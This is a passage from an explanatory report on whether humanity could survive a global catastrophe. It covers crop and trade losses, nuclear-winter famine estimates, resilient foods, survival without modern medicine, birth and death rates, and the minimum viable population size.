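The last column compares fields with the heaviest use of an input to similar fields with none. Pesticides matter most for wheat, which loses 39% of its yield without them. Soybeans hardly need nitrogen fertiliser, since bacteria in their roots take nitrogen from the air. For rice, the paper gives the effect of nitrogen as 45% in one place and 18% in another. The model predicts that rice would yield over 10% more without pesticides, a result that Moersdorf and colleagues suspect comes from poor data. Farmers tend to use these inputs together, so the total losses are probably more reliable than the share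 attributed to each input.

African yields would fall by about 26%, with little difference between the first year and later years, because many African farmers use few industrial inputs now. North American yields would fall by about 30% in the first year and 48% after that, and parts of central Europe could lose up to 75%.

The true losses would probably be larger than Moersdorf and colleagues estimated. They had no worldwide data on seed, and many farmers buy new hybrid maize seed every year because saved seed performs worse. The four crops cover roughly 730 million hectares and would need about 150 million working cattle if each animal worked five hectares. The world has ten times as many cattle, but few have ever pulled a plough. An earlier estimate, based on pre-industrial yields, put the loss at 60%.

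Even so, losing half the harvest would not necessarily kill half the people. Farms grow nearly 6,000 kilocalories of edible crops per person per day, more than twice what people need, and much of this goes to animals and biofuel. Half the harvest would still provide about 3,000 kilocalories, minus what people kept for seed or lost to rats and mould. In theory, that could feed nearly everyone, but the grain would be in places such as Iowa and Ukraine, and after the first year there would be almost no diesel to take it to cities such as Lagos or Tokyo.

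### Food trade after a catastrophe

Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues (2025), in *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes*, took the 2022 trade in the same four crops and cut each country's exports by the same percentage as its yields would fall. After an infrastructure loss, most countries would lose 25% to 50% of their food imports. They also modelled a war between India and Pakistan that put 37 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere. In that case most countries would lose 50% to 100% of their imports, although the typical country's wheat yield would fall by about as much as after an infrastructure loss.

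The difference arises because cold does the most harm at high latitudes in the Northern Hemisphere, where the United States, Canada and Russia grow much of the wheat that other countries buy. Australia would be the only major wheat exporter left. If the war also destroyed the world's infrastructure, many countries would lose 70% to 100% of their food imports.

Exports would probably fall further than in the model. Suppose a country grows 100 million tonnes of wheat, uses 70 million and exports 30 million. If its harvest falls by 30%, it has just enough for itself, but in the model it still exports 21 million tonnes. A real government would be tempted to ban exports, as several did during the rice crisis of 2007–2008, when the world price roughly tripled although there was no shortage of rice. The model is pessimistic in other ways, since importers cannot look for new suppliers and exporters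 cannot free up grain by feeding less of it to animals. For infrastructure loss, though, the import figures look like an upper limit, because Jehn and colleagues did not model the lack of fuel for ships and ports.

### When soot blocks the sun

A *sunlight loss* is a sudden, years-long dimming of the sun by soot, dust or sulphate. In a nuclear war, burning cities could fill the air with soot. Rain washes soot out of the lower atmosphere within weeks, but soot that reaches the stratosphere, above the rain clouds, can spread around the world and stay there for years.

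In 2022, a team led by climate scientists at Rutgers University published the best-known estimate of the famine that would follow. They modeled how six amounts of soot would affect the climate, then used the results to simulate crops, pasture and sea fishing in each country. They assumed that international food trade would stop and that people would eat all stored food within the first year. They also assumed that in the second year each country would give 1,911 kilocalories a day to as many people as it could and nothing to the rest.

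| Soot (million tonnes) | Nuclear weapons used on cities | Direct deaths | Change in world food calories, livestock fed as before | Change if half the feed goes to people | People without food by the end of the second year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 27 million | −8% | +14% | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 | 52 million | −24% | −6% | 926 million |
| 27 | 250 | 97 million | −33% | −17% | 1.4 billion |
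| 37 | 250 | 127 million | −42% | −28% | 2.1 billion |
| 47 | 500 | 164 million | −49% | −37% | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 | 360 million | −81% | −77% | 5.3 billion |

The last column assumes that half the grain now fed to animals goes to people, and it uses the 2010 population of 6.7 billion. The five smaller cases are wars between India and Pakistan with different numbers and sizes of weapons. The largest is a war of the United States and its allies against Russia, which would make the air over farmland up to 15°C colder. By comparison, the whole planet was about 5°C colder than now during the last ice age. Fish would be less affected than crops, but sea fishing provides only about 0.5% of the calories people eat.

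In the smallest war, the world would have 14% more food than before, but 255 million people would still lack enough food because they live in countries that cannot feed themselves. By the Rutgers team's figures, stopping all food trade would leave about 350 million people without enough food even if there were no war. In the case with 47 million tonnes of soot, everyone could eat enough if people ate all the animal feed, wasted nothing at home and shared food equally across the world. In that case, without trade, 2.5 billion would starve. Up to about 50 million tonnes of soot, the death toll therefore depends more on political decisions about food than on the weather.

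After the largest war, there would be too little food for everyone, however it was shared. About 1.4 billion people would still have food at the end of the second year, but harvests would be worst in the third and fourth years, and more people could die then.

### The dispute over soot and crops

The amount of soot in the stratosphere is roughly the area burned × the fuel per square metre × the share of fuel that turns into soot × the share of soot that reaches that height, so errors in these factors multiply. If three of them were half what the Rutgers team assumed, the largest war would produce 19 million tonnes of soot instead of 150 million, and the number of people without food would drop from 5.3 billion to about one billion.

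At the request of Congress, the National Academies published an independent review, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). It contains no original modelling and no new estimate of soot or deaths. It found the most uncertainty in how cities burn and how people respond. The city fires of the Second World War may be a poor guide because builders now use different materials. Nobody knows how well the rubble of a bombed city burns, or how much of the rising soot would be washed out by rain.

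The committee also criticised older studies for assuming that countries would have tens of thousands of large warheads, far more than they have now, and would use them all. Its own scenario for a large war has 2,000 warheads, less than half the number in the Rutgers team's largest case. This makes 150 million tonnes of soot look less likely, but the committee did not dismiss the danger. It called for several groups to run the same scenarios through different models, as climate scientists do for global warming.

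*How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) describes the scientists as divided. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter and the food system* (Jehn, 2026) notes that estimates of how readily modern cities would burn vary so widely that some make nuclear winter impossible and others make it certain. Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory have found much milder effects, but outsiders cannot easily get the data and code to check their results. The more alarming results come from a small number of researchers, many of whom rely on the same climate simulations. The Rutgers team's table is therefore more useful for estimating how many people would go hungry at a given level of soot than for predicting what a war would do.

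Crop models add a separate uncertainty. *Adapting agriculture to climate catastrophes* (2025) used a different crop model to simulate maize, which included damage from ultraviolet light and had farmers switch to faster-growing varieties. PreventionWeb's *Simulating the unthinkable* reports that the world's maize harvest would fall by 7% with about 5 million tonnes of soot and by 80% with about 150 million. These figures are close to the Rutgers team's results for crops overall. The researchers suggest preparing seed kits of varieties that mature quickly in the cold.

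Until recently nobody had tested such models on living plants. In *Crop yields under simulated nuclear winter*, Blouin, Abrams and colleagues (2026) grew wheat, canola and potatoes in chambers with the light and temperature of an extreme nuclear winter. In the chamber that imitated the tropics, at 18–20°C and with light about a tenth as bright as the midday sun, wheat yielded 2.1 to 2.3 tonnes per hectare, or 60% of the present world average. Canola and potatoes did about as well as they do on ordinary farms. In the temperate chamber, the wheat stems collapsed under their own weight. Hand harvesting still recovered some grain, but a combine harvester would recover much less.

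Existing crop models do not include this kind of collapse, so they may overestimate wheat harvests in places such as France or Kansas. The tropical results are encouraging for plans to move cold-tolerant crops towards the equator. Both findings are preliminary because the tropical wheat came from only six pots, and the canola and potato yields there came from single pots.

### How stocks and new foods could change the death toll

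In 2010 the world's food supply was 2,855 kilocalories per person per day. Households wasted about a fifth, so people ate around 2,280. After the largest war, with half the animal feed going to people, about 520 would be left, and everyone would starve if it were shared equally. If governments instead gave 1,911 kilocalories to as many people as possible, the food would support 27% of humanity with perfect worldwide trade and 20% without any trade. Ending household waste would raise the 27% to 34%.

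Stored food would buy time. The world's reserves usually last between four and seven months, according to Moersdorf and colleagues, while Jehn's overview gives about nine. If reserves could feed everyone for S months, and harvests still cover a share h of what people need, the reserves last

S ÷ (1 − h) months

With six months of reserves and h = 0.27, as after the largest war, everyone could eat for about eight months. With 37 million tonnes of soot, h would be about 0.86 and the same reserves would last three and a half years. These figures assume that people ration from the first day and share across borders. The Rutgers team assumed that people would use up stocks in the first year, which changes the death toll a lot in the smaller wars and less in the largest one.

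After the largest war, nearly three quarters of everyone's food would have to come from new sources before the eight months were over. *Resilient foods* are those that people can produce when ordinary farming fails. García Martínez, Behr and colleagues reviewed the options in *Resilient Foods for Preventing Global Famine* (2025) and stressed that producers would have to expand quickly. Seaweed could grow on ropes in tropical seas, farmers near the equator could plant potatoes or put up simple greenhouses, and paper mills could break down wood into sugar. García Martínez, Behr and Denkenberger found in *Food Without Agriculture* (2024) that fermentation and chemical synthesis could supply every macronutrient, amino acid and vitamin that people need. A mixed diet of resilient foods would probably not cause any life-threatening deficiency, though people might run short of vitamins D, E and K.

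David Denkenberger, an engineer, helped found the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which has done much of this research. He also co-wrote *Food system adaptation and maintaining trade could mitigate global famine* (Rivers, Hinge and colleagues, 2024), which looks at the same 150 million tonnes of soot as the largest Rutgers case. The researchers used linear optimisation, a method for finding the best use of limited resources, and ran their model with and without food trade. They concluded that trade, food aid and rapid adaptation together could prevent many of the famine deaths, and possibly all of them.

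For the same darkened world, one model puts the death toll above five billion and another finds it could be close to zero. Most of the gap comes from their assumptions about how people respond. The Rutgers team assumed almost no adaptation and no trade. Rivers and colleagues used an optimisation model to show what a well-organised world could achieve, so they left out panic, hoarding and bad decisions. Critics object that countries are unlikely to cooperate so well just after a nuclear war. The countries with the most paper mills and chemical plants might also be the ones under attack.

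Jehn, a co-author of the optimistic study, largely accepts this. In his overview, he finds nothing in physics or current technology that would stop humanity from producing enough food in a nuclear winter. The obstacles are trade and coordination, and researchers have hardly begun to study how either could survive such a war. Poor countries might go hungry even if resilient foods worked well elsewhere, because they would need to import the food or the equipment. Nobody can reliably estimate how likely cooperation would be, so a death toll anywhere between the two extremes is possible.

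### If all farming stopped

In *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture*, Richards (2025) asks whether the United States could feed itself if every crop died overnight and nobody could ever grow plants outdoors again. Richards knows of no threat likely to cause this and treats the scenario as an idealised worst case. A country that could survive it could probably survive any lesser failure of its farms, as long as its industry still worked.

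American food stocks are at their lowest in September, just before the maize and soybean harvests. They could then feed the country for 21 to 22 months if people ate 2,100 kilocalories a day, cut their waste sharply and gave no grain to animals or biofuel plants. Stored crops would provide food for 617 days, stored meat and dairy for 24, and slaughtered livestock for another 44. In December the stocks would last almost 70 months. Extra fishing and sugar made from wood could add about four months to the September figure, if fish and timber were still available.

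The country would have to replace farming before the stocks ran out. Growing crops indoors under lamps would take almost seven times as much electricity as the United States generates. Richards found a better option in bacteria that feed on methane, the main component of natural gas. A factory pumps gas, oxygen and nutrients into a tank of water, where the bacteria multiply, then filters and dries them into a protein-rich powder. Companies already make this powder, mostly for animal feed.

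Feeding all Americans this way would require about $530 billion worth of factories, or roughly $1,600 per person. The factories would use about 16% of the country's annual gas production and 6% of its electricity, and the country has enough gas to run them for more than five centuries. Bacteria grown with current methods do not provide a complete diet, so people would also need other foods or supplements. Richards thinks the country could probably build the factories in time even if the disaster struck in September, but with so little time to spare that engineers might need to prepare the plans beforehand.

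For these figures, Richards assumes that the disaster damages only agriculture and kills no one directly, and that power stations, pipelines and steelworks keep running without imports. People would also have to accept strict rationing for almost two years while new factories were built. Richards chose the United States because it is among the best-placed countries, and most others have far less stored food per person.

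This makes the work more relevant to preventing collapse than to surviving it. A country that could replace its farms with factories might never lose its critical systems, which would lower P(C | T). After an infrastructure loss, there would be no electricity or gas for the tanks. Survivors would depend on plants again and have to live on leftover food until they could grow enough.

### How long the leftovers would last

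The *grace period* is the time during which survivors can live on goods left over from before the collapse. Rodriguez, who takes the term from Dartnell's *The Knowledge*, expects it to last between one and ten years. A simple estimate is

G = S × N₀ × u ÷ N

where S is the number of months for which the stocks could have fed the original population N₀, u is the share of the stocks that survivors can reach before it spoils, and N is the number of survivors.

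Suppose the world has six months of food for eight billion people, a catastrophe kills 90% of them almost at once, and the 800 million survivors can use half the food. Then G = 6 × 8 billion × 0.5 ÷ 800 million, or 30 months. That would give most survivors two or three growing seasons to learn to farm.

If the same number of people died steadily over four months, the survivors would have much less food. The population would average 4.4 billion over that time and, at full rations, would eat 17.6 billion of the 24 billion person-months of usable food, leaving the survivors only eight months' supply. A fast pandemic could therefore leave its survivors with more food than a slow breakdown that killed just as many.

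The formula gives unrealistic results when there are very few survivors. For 800,000 people it gives a grace period of 2,500 years, but the food would rot long before then. Rats and mould can ruin the grain in an untended silo within a year or two, while most tinned food stays edible for several years and sealed dry grain for decades. The grace period would then depend on how well the food kept and how close people lived to it. Rodriguez's upper figure of ten years seems reasonable for a small group with a large warehouse nearby, but too high for most people in a crowded region.

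### How many people the land could support

Once the leftovers are gone, the population is limited by the *carrying capacity*, the number of people a way of getting food can support. For foragers, who live by hunting, fishing and gathering, this is roughly the area of usable land multiplied by the number of people each square kilometre can feed. The world has about 130 million square kilometres of ice-free land. Foragers have lived at densities from about one person per 100 square kilometres in deserts and tundra to more than one per square kilometre on rich coasts. A worldwide average of 0.08 people per square kilometre would give about 10 million people. This fits most estimates of the population just before farming began, which range from about one million to 15 million.

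The true figure today could be several times higher or lower. Survivors would have steel knives, fishing nets and many stray cattle, but far fewer large wild animals than their ancestors had. All the wild land mammals on Earth weigh about 20 million tonnes, enough meat to feed the present population for roughly one day. If all eight billion people tried to survive by hunting, almost none could.

Farming with hand tools and draft animals could support hundreds of times as many. The world has about 1.5 billion hectares of cropland. Suppose farmers leave a third of it fallow each year to restore the soil, harvest one tonne of grain per hectare from the rest, and lose half of that to seed, spoilage and feed for working animals. That would leave 500 million tonnes to eat. A tonne of grain contains about 3.4 million kilocalories, enough for 4.4 people for a year, so the harvest would feed 2.2 billion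 people. A yield of 0.7 tonnes per hectare would support about 1.5 billion, and a yield of two tonnes about 4.4 billion.

Historical population figures are similar. About a billion people were alive in 1800 and 1.6 billion in 1900, almost all of them fed without synthetic fertiliser and from less farmland than people use now. The yields that Moersdorf and colleagues predict after an infrastructure loss would put the population limit towards the top of the range. Worn-out soil, lost seed and long-term warming could all lower it.

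Rodriguez expects that, even with normal sunlight, only several tens of millions of people could live indefinitely by foraging and subsistence farming once leftover supplies run out. That is more than foraging alone could probably support, but only a few per cent of the number farming could. There would be plenty of land, so the limit would be people's ability to live off it. Rodriguez's figure looks low, given that well over a billion people already depend on small farms and many of them use few purchased inputs.

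### Why famine would slow down

Suppose eight billion people depend on harvests that can support two billion. At first there is only a quarter of the food they need. When the population has fallen to four billion, the same harvest provides half of what they need, and at two billion it is enough for everyone. If the number of deaths each month is proportional to the number of people beyond the carrying capacity K, then after t months the population is

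N(t) = K + (N₀ − K) × 2^(−t/h)

where h is the time it takes for the excess population to halve. With h at six months, eight billion people would become 5 billion after six months, 3.5 billion after a year and 2.75 billion after eighteen months. Three billion people die in the first six months and 750 million in the third. The famine is far deadlier than any in history, yet the population never falls below K.

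That conclusion assumes that K stays the same, but a bad famine can reduce K. Hungry families eat their seed and their oxen, and a village weakened by disease may fail to plant in time. If people eat half their seed, the next harvest may be half as large. In some places the food supply could fall as fast as the population until no one was left, especially where inexperienced farmers grew less than they ate.

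It is much harder for this to happen everywhere. As numbers fall, each survivor has more land, tools and abandoned livestock, and needs to find only a little seed. Even after a severe loss of sunlight, the sky would clear, and Rodriguez expects survivors to need other ways of getting food for at most a decade. For hunger alone to cause extinction, K would have to stay close to zero in every region for longer than the leftovers lasted. The Rutgers team's worst case leaves food for 1.4 billion people in the second year. Even if that figure were a hundred times too high, there would be food for 14 million.

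## Living without modern medicine

After a global collapse, people with enough to eat would still face infections, injuries and difficult births without hospitals, drugs or safe tap water. Many would die of conditions that people survive today. A group's survival would depend on enough girls growing up and having children to replace the women who died. The loss of medicine would therefore add to the mass deaths of the first years and also affect P(X | T, C, D), the probability that every remaining group dies out.

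### The first weeks and months

Patients on ventilators would die within minutes or hours of the last generator stopping. People with type 1 diabetes, whose bodies make little or no insulin, can die within days of losing their supply, according to *Diabetes and natural and man-made disasters*. Ogle, Wang and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Global type 1 diabetes prevalence, incidence, and mortality estimates 2025* that about 9.5 million people have the disease.

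Kidney failure would kill almost as quickly. In 2023 about 4.6 million people were living on dialysis or with a transplanted kidney, according to *The updated global burden of chronic kidney disease*, roughly 3.6 million of them on dialysis. The *Position statement of the Brazilian Society of Nephrology on the refusal and discontinuation of dialysis* cites a study of 259,343 patients in which those who stopped treatment survived a median of seven days afterwards. Older people stop dialysis more often, so younger patients might survive somewhat longer.

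These groups total about 14 million people, less than 0.2% of humanity. More than 30 million others take HIV drugs, and most would die over several years without them. Deaths from heart disease, cancer, epilepsy and severe asthma could bring the total to a few per cent of the world's population. But many of these patients are past the age of having children, so their deaths would have less effect on the size of the next generation.

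Leftover drugs would delay some of the deaths. Rodriguez includes pharmacy stock in the grace period's supplies, and if a pandemic killed 99% of people, each survivor could have a hundred times the usual share. Many tablets stay potent for years, but insulin is reliable for only about a month unrefrigerated.

Wartime shortages give only a weak idea of what would follow. *Awareness of diabetes and diabetic retinopathy among a group of diabetic patients* surveyed 260 patients in Damascus hospitals and found that 41% had gone without their medication for at least a month during the Syrian war, mostly because they could not get it. The survey could not include anyone who had died. Most people with diabetes have type 2, which usually kills much more slowly than type 1 when untreated.

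### When clinics close

Wars can overwhelm a health system even while its hospitals are still open. *Seven days of chaos in the ER* (Bouscaren, 2026) reports that renewed fighting in September 2026 brought Ethiopia's health system close to collapse, and that the wounded filled a hospital's entire emergency room.

The Democratic Republic of the Congo went through a much longer breakdown. The International Rescue Committee, an aid organisation, estimated that 5.4 million more people died there between 1998 and 2007 than would have died in normal times. Violence caused fewer than a tenth of these deaths, and most of the rest came from malaria, diarrhoea, pneumonia and malnutrition. Critics argued that the estimate assumed too low a normal death rate, so the true figure may be much smaller. Despite the deaths, the country's population grew by more than a quarter over those years, because women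 had more than six children on average. Some aid and vaccines got through, which would not happen in a global collapse.

An epidemic can also cut off treatment for other diseases. Ebola killed about 11,300 people in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone in 2014 and 2015. It also disrupted clinics, and researchers at Yale estimated that another 10,600 people died of malaria, HIV and tuberculosis because they could not get care. The effects of lapsed vaccination take longer to appear. After the Soviet Union broke up, diphtheria returned and killed about 5,000 people during the 1990s.

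Childbirth would become far more dangerous. In the 1970s and early 1980s, a religious group in Indiana refused all medical care, and about nine of its women died for every 1,000 births, roughly a hundred times the rate in the rest of the state. At that rate, a woman who gave birth six times would have about a 5% chance of dying from it. These women were well fed, but in one remote district of Afghanistan around 2000, researchers found a rate of about 65 per 1,000, which would kill a third of women over six births.

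Survivors would at least know things that no doctor knew in 1800. In 1847 Ignaz Semmelweis made doctors at a Vienna maternity clinic wash their hands in chlorinated lime, and the share of mothers who died fell from 11% in 1846 to about 1% in 1848. Boiled water with some salt and sugar saves most cholera patients who can drink it. People could wash their hands and make this drink without factories, provided they had soap and firewood.

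### How long people live without doctors

*Longevity among hunter-gatherers* (Gurven and Kaplan, 2006), a draft of a paper published the next year, compared survival by age among peoples with little or no access to modern medicine. Among hunter-gatherers, 58% of children lived to 15, and 61% of those lived to 45. Among peoples who also grew crops, 64% lived to 15. People who reached 45 could expect to live about two more decades.

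Medicine and sanitation make the biggest difference early in life. In their late teens, hunter-gatherers' death rate was about ten times that of Americans the same age in 2002, but at 70 it was less than three times as high. If people today died at hunter-gatherers' rates for their age, roughly 3% of the world's population would die each year. That is more than 200 million people, compared with about 60 million now.

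Preindustrial farmers lived about as long as hunter-gatherers, or less. Volk and Atkinson (2013), in *Infant and child death in the human environment of evolutionary adaptation*, combined figures for 20 hunter-gatherer and 43 historical populations and estimated that 27% of babies died in their first year and 47.5% of children died before puberty. Life expectancy at birth in Sweden was 34 years in 1751, and the country's population grew by about a third over the next fifty years. Historians usually put Roman life expectancy at about 25, according to *Does the longevity of the Sardinian population date back to Roman times?*, but they take that figure from model life tables because few Roman records survive.

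In *Periodic catastrophes over human evolutionary history are necessary to explain the forager population paradox*, Gurven and Davison (2019) calculated growth rates for ten peoples who lived by foraging, simple farming or herding. All ten populations were growing. The number of births below is for women who live through their childbearing years.

| People | Life expectancy at birth | Births per woman | Growth per year | Growth stops if death rates multiply by |
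|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsimane (Bolivia) | 43 | 9.2 | 3.8% | 3.2 |
| Yanomamo (Venezuela and Brazil) | 41 | 7.9 | 3.3% | 2.5 |
| Ache (Paraguay) | 37 | 8.2 | 2.6% | 2.2 |
| Northern Territory Aborigines (Australia) | 50 | 4.3 | 1.7% | 2.3 |
| Hadza (Tanzania) | 35 | 6.2 | 1.4% | 1.5 |
| Agta (Philippines) | 21 | 6.9 | 0.5% | 1.1 |
| Herero (Namibia) | 50 | 3.3 | 0.5% | 1.3 |
| Hiwi (Venezuela) | 27 | 5.5 | 0.4% | 1.1 |
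| Gainj (Papua New Guinea) | 31 | 4.3 | 0.3% | 1.1 |
| Ju/'hoansi (Botswana and Namibia) | 34 | 4.3 | 0.2% | 1.1 |
| Average of the ten | 35 | 6.0 | 1.7% | 1.7 |

Some of these populations have a narrower margin than the average. The Agta, Hiwi, Gainj and Ju/'hoansi would all stop growing if their death rates rose by 6% to 12%.

These growth rates also cannot be typical of the distant past. A population of 100 growing by 1% a year would reach the present world population in about two thousand years, yet humanity grew by less than 0.1% a year for most of the time since farming began. Gurven and Davison think the most likely explanation is that ordinary death rates were somewhat higher, or birth rates lower, and that catastrophes repeatedly cut populations back.

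Anthropologists could also study only peoples that had survived. Gurven and Kaplan cite a count in which 33 of 105 isolated indigenous groups in Brazil in 1900 had died out by 1957. The life tables are good evidence that populations can grow without doctors in ordinary times, but weaker evidence about times of upheaval.

### Would births replace deaths?

The *net reproduction rate*, R, is the average number of daughters a newborn girl will go on to have if birth and death rates stay the same. Demographers calculate it as

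R = Σ l(x) × m(x)

where l(x) is the share of girls who live to age x, m(x) is the average number of daughters a woman has at that age, and Σ means adding up the results for all ages. If R is above 1, each generation of women is larger than the one before, and if it stays below 1 the population eventually shrinks. A simpler version comes close enough:

R ≈ B × g × s

Here B is the number of births per woman, g is the share of babies who are girls, and s is the share of girls who survive to childbearing age. About 105 boys are born for every 100 girls, so g is 48.8%. The best measure of s is survival to the average age of mothers, about 28, because some women die before they have had all their children. If 58% of girls reach 15 and 61% of those reach 45, about 47% should be alive at 28.

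With six births per woman and a slightly lower survival rate of 45%,

R = 6 × 0.488 × 0.45 = 1.32

Each generation of women would be 32% larger than the last, which over 28 years is growth of about 1% a year. At six births per woman, the population would shrink only if survival fell below 1 ÷ (6 × 0.488), or about 34%.

The result depends heavily on the number of births:

| Births per woman | Daughters per newborn girl at 45% survival | Long-run change per year | Survival needed to avoid shrinking |
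|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.44 | −2.9% | Impossible |
| 3 | 0.66 | −1.5% | 68% |
| 4 | 0.88 | −0.5% | 51% |
| 5 | 1.10 | +0.3% | 41% |
| 6 | 1.32 | +1.0% | 34% |
| 7 | 1.54 | +1.5% | 29% |
| 8 | 1.76 | +2.0% | 26% |

Women worldwide now have about 2.2 children on average. If that number stayed the same while survival dropped to 45%, each generation would be less than half the size of the last. Women would need to have about 4.6 children on average to keep the population steady.

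Births would probably increase once contraceptives ran out, but perhaps not by enough to offset deaths. French couples were already limiting their families in the early nineteenth century, long before modern contraceptives. Survivors in a country such as Japan, where about half the people are over 49, would also include relatively few women of childbearing age.

However, one growing group would be enough for humanity to survive, even if the worldwide average were too low to sustain the population. In Chad, Somalia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, women still have about six children, so people there would not need to start having larger families. Decline elsewhere would also be slow. Eight million people who went on having 2.2 children per woman at 45% survival would take about 350 years to dwindle to a thousand, ignoring their ages at the start. During that time, their descendants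 could start having larger families.

### Why disease could be worse than in the past

Hunter-gatherers lived in small, scattered bands, but a collapse would begin with billions of people in crowded places. In July 1994, between 500,000 and 800,000 Rwandans fled to camps around Goma, in what was then Zaire, where many drank untreated water from a lake. Nearly 50,000 people, 6% to 10% of everyone there, died in the first month, most of them from cholera or dysentery. Death rates fell sharply in the second month, after aid agencies had brought in clean water. After a global collapse, similar outbreaks could occur wherever people gathered around a grain store or a working well, and they would last longer without outside aid.

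Crowds also sustain diseases that early human bands rarely met. Measles, for example, needs several hundred thousand people in regular contact, or it runs out of people to infect. It would probably disappear from small, isolated groups but could return once nobody was immune. Vaccinated adults may stay protected for life, but their grandchildren would have no protection.

When measles reached the Faroe Islands in 1846 after an absence of 65 years, about 6,000 of the 7,800 inhabitants fell ill within months. Fewer than 3% of the sick died, but other isolated peoples have suffered far more from new diseases. Gurven and Davison cite an analysis of 117 epidemics that followed outside contact in and around the Amazon. These epidemics killed about 30% of the population on average. About 40% of the Ache died within a decade of contact. Many of these populations were growing again within ten years,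 but they lived on land that could still feed them.

Hunger makes infections deadlier and reduces births. During the Dutch famine of 1944–45, the number of babies conceived fell by about half, but it recovered quickly. Among the Hadza, a single very dry year cut the birth rate from about six per woman to four. Some infections lower the birth rate for much longer by making people sterile. The Efe of central Africa averaged only 2.6 births per woman for this reason, which at 45% survival gives an R of 0.57. Such a disease could be more dangerous to a small population than one that killed many people in a single outbreak.

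Moderate falls in births and survival could turn growth into decline. If births fell from 6 to 4.5 per woman and survival from 45% to 38%, R would be 0.83, and the population would shrink by about half every century. Gurven and Davison also modelled rare disasters, the worst of which multiplied child deaths by five and adult deaths by twenty for a year. For the average of the ten peoples in their study, one such year in every 12 would stop growth. If women had five births and ordinary death rates were 20% higher, one such year in every 120 would be enough. Rodriguez names the frequency and severity of such shocks as one of her main uncertainties.

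A pandemic that caused the collapse and then stayed among the survivors would be the most serious case, because it would be a common cause. Suppose it kills a share d of each generation before they have children, in addition to all other deaths. Then

R = 1.32 × (1 − d)

and the population shrinks if d is more than 24%. Smallpox caused about a tenth of all deaths in eighteenth-century Europe, while the population grew. A disease that killed half of every generation would reduce R to 0.66, and even eight births per woman would not make up for it.

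No known disease has killed so large a share of every generation across the world. A disease that spreads quickly and leaves people immune tends to die out in small, separate groups, unless it can persist in animals or in people who carry it for years. Survivors with some natural resistance would also pass that resistance on to their children. People might avoid strangers for fear of infection, which would protect them from the disease but could leave small groups short of partners and lead to inbreeding. To end the species by itself, even a disease that never died out would have to reach every inhabited island and valley and keep the population of each one shrinking for generations.

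## How few survivors could keep the species going

If each newborn girl has 1.32 daughters on average, as in the example of six births per woman and 45% survival, a large population grows by about 1% a year. A band of a dozen people with the same averages could still die out after one bad winter or a run of baby boys. The *minimum viable population* is the smallest population likely to persist for a stated time despite chance events and inbreeding. The figure depends on the length of time and the chance of survival that the biologist chooses. A group that would probably last a century may be far too small to have a 99% chance of lasting forty generations.

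### Chance deaths and missing partners

Suppose each newborn girl has R daughters on average, and the actual number varies at random from one girl to the next. Her female line dies out if every one of her daughters' lines does. With the simplest kind of random variation (a Poisson distribution), the probability q of this satisfies

q = exp(−R(1 − q))

For a group that starts with n girls, the probability that all their lines die out is qⁿ.

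| Daughters per newborn girl | 1 girl at the start | 10 girls | 50 girls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.32 | 56% | 0.3% | Almost 0 |
| 1.10 | 82% | 14% | 0.006% |
| 1.02 | 96% | 67% | 14% |
| 1.00 or fewer | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A few dozen girls are therefore enough if the group is growing well, but not if it is barely growing. The true risk is higher because real families vary more than this and a drought or epidemic strikes all the girls in a group at once.

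Small groups can also run short of one sex. Five children will all be boys or all be girls about once in 16 times, but twenty children only about once in half a million. An uneven balance matters for inbreeding too. Geneticists measure this with the *effective population size*, the size of an idealised population that would lose genetic variety at the same rate as the real one. For M men and F women it is roughly

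Nₑ = 4MF ÷ (M + F)

A group of 90 women and 10 men has an effective size of only 36.

### Inbreeding and the 50/500 rule

Most people carry a few harmful gene variants that have no effect unless a child inherits the same one from both parents. This happens more often when the parents are related, and everyone in a small group soon becomes related. A group with an effective size of Nₑ loses 1 ÷ (2Nₑ) of its genetic variety each generation. In 1980 the geneticist Ian Franklin proposed an effective size of at least 50 to limit inbreeding in the short term, because animal breeders had found that livestock could tolerate a loss of about 1% per generation. He proposed 500 for the long term, so that a species would keep enough variety to adapt.

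Other biologists have revised this 50/500 rule upwards. Russell Lande argued in 1995 for replacing 500 with 5,000, because most new mutations are too harmful to help a species adapt. In 2014 Richard Frankham and two colleagues recommended at least 100 instead of 50, and at least 1,000 instead of 500. These are effective sizes, and a wild population often needs several times as many animals to reach them. In a 2007 review of 212 species, the median estimate of the minimum viable population was about 4,200. The estimates varied enormously between species, and they don't account for human abilities such as storing grain and boiling water.

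Estimates for humans differ mainly because researchers set different requirements. In 2018 Frédéric Marin and Camille Beluffi simulated a 6,300-year starship voyage and found that 98 people could be enough if strict rules stopped close relatives from having children together. Cameron Smith had recommended 14,000 to 44,000 in 2014, to preserve most of humanity's genetic variety and allow for disasters on board. Rodriguez uses 100 to 1,000, and *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021) gives the number as about 300. The lower end of her range is an assumption from *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction* (Hanson, 2007). Hanson, an economist, reasoned from founder groups of about seventy and chose 100 as a reference point.

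Inbreeding does most of its damage in groups that stay small. In modern studies, about 3.5 more of every 100 children die before adulthood if their parents are first cousins. After thirty generations at an effective size of 50, a group would be as inbred as if everyone's parents were brother and sister, which is four times as inbred as the children of first cousins. If the extra deaths rose in proportion, survival to childbearing age would fall from 45% to 31%, and R would fall from 1.32 to 0.91, so the group would start to shrink. But if the group grew by 32% in each generation, inbreeding would never exceed about 4%, which is less than for the children of first cousins. Fifty people could therefore recover if they had room to expand, but might slowly die out on an island that could feed only fifty.

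### What founder groups show

Hanson supports the figure of seventy with genetic studies of the first settlers of Polynesia and the Americas. But the New Zealand study estimated about 70 women, and the American one estimated an effective population size of under 80, so both groups probably included well over a hundred people. Rodriguez points to Ashkenazi Jews, some 10 million people who descend from about 350 who lived 600 to 800 years ago. They have higher rates of Tay-Sachs disease, cystic fibrosis and several other illnesses, but their numbers still grew quickly, so Rodriguez does not think that a group below the minimum is bound to die out. This example is weak evidence about isolated survivors, because the founders lived among millions of other Europeans, who grew food and traded with them.

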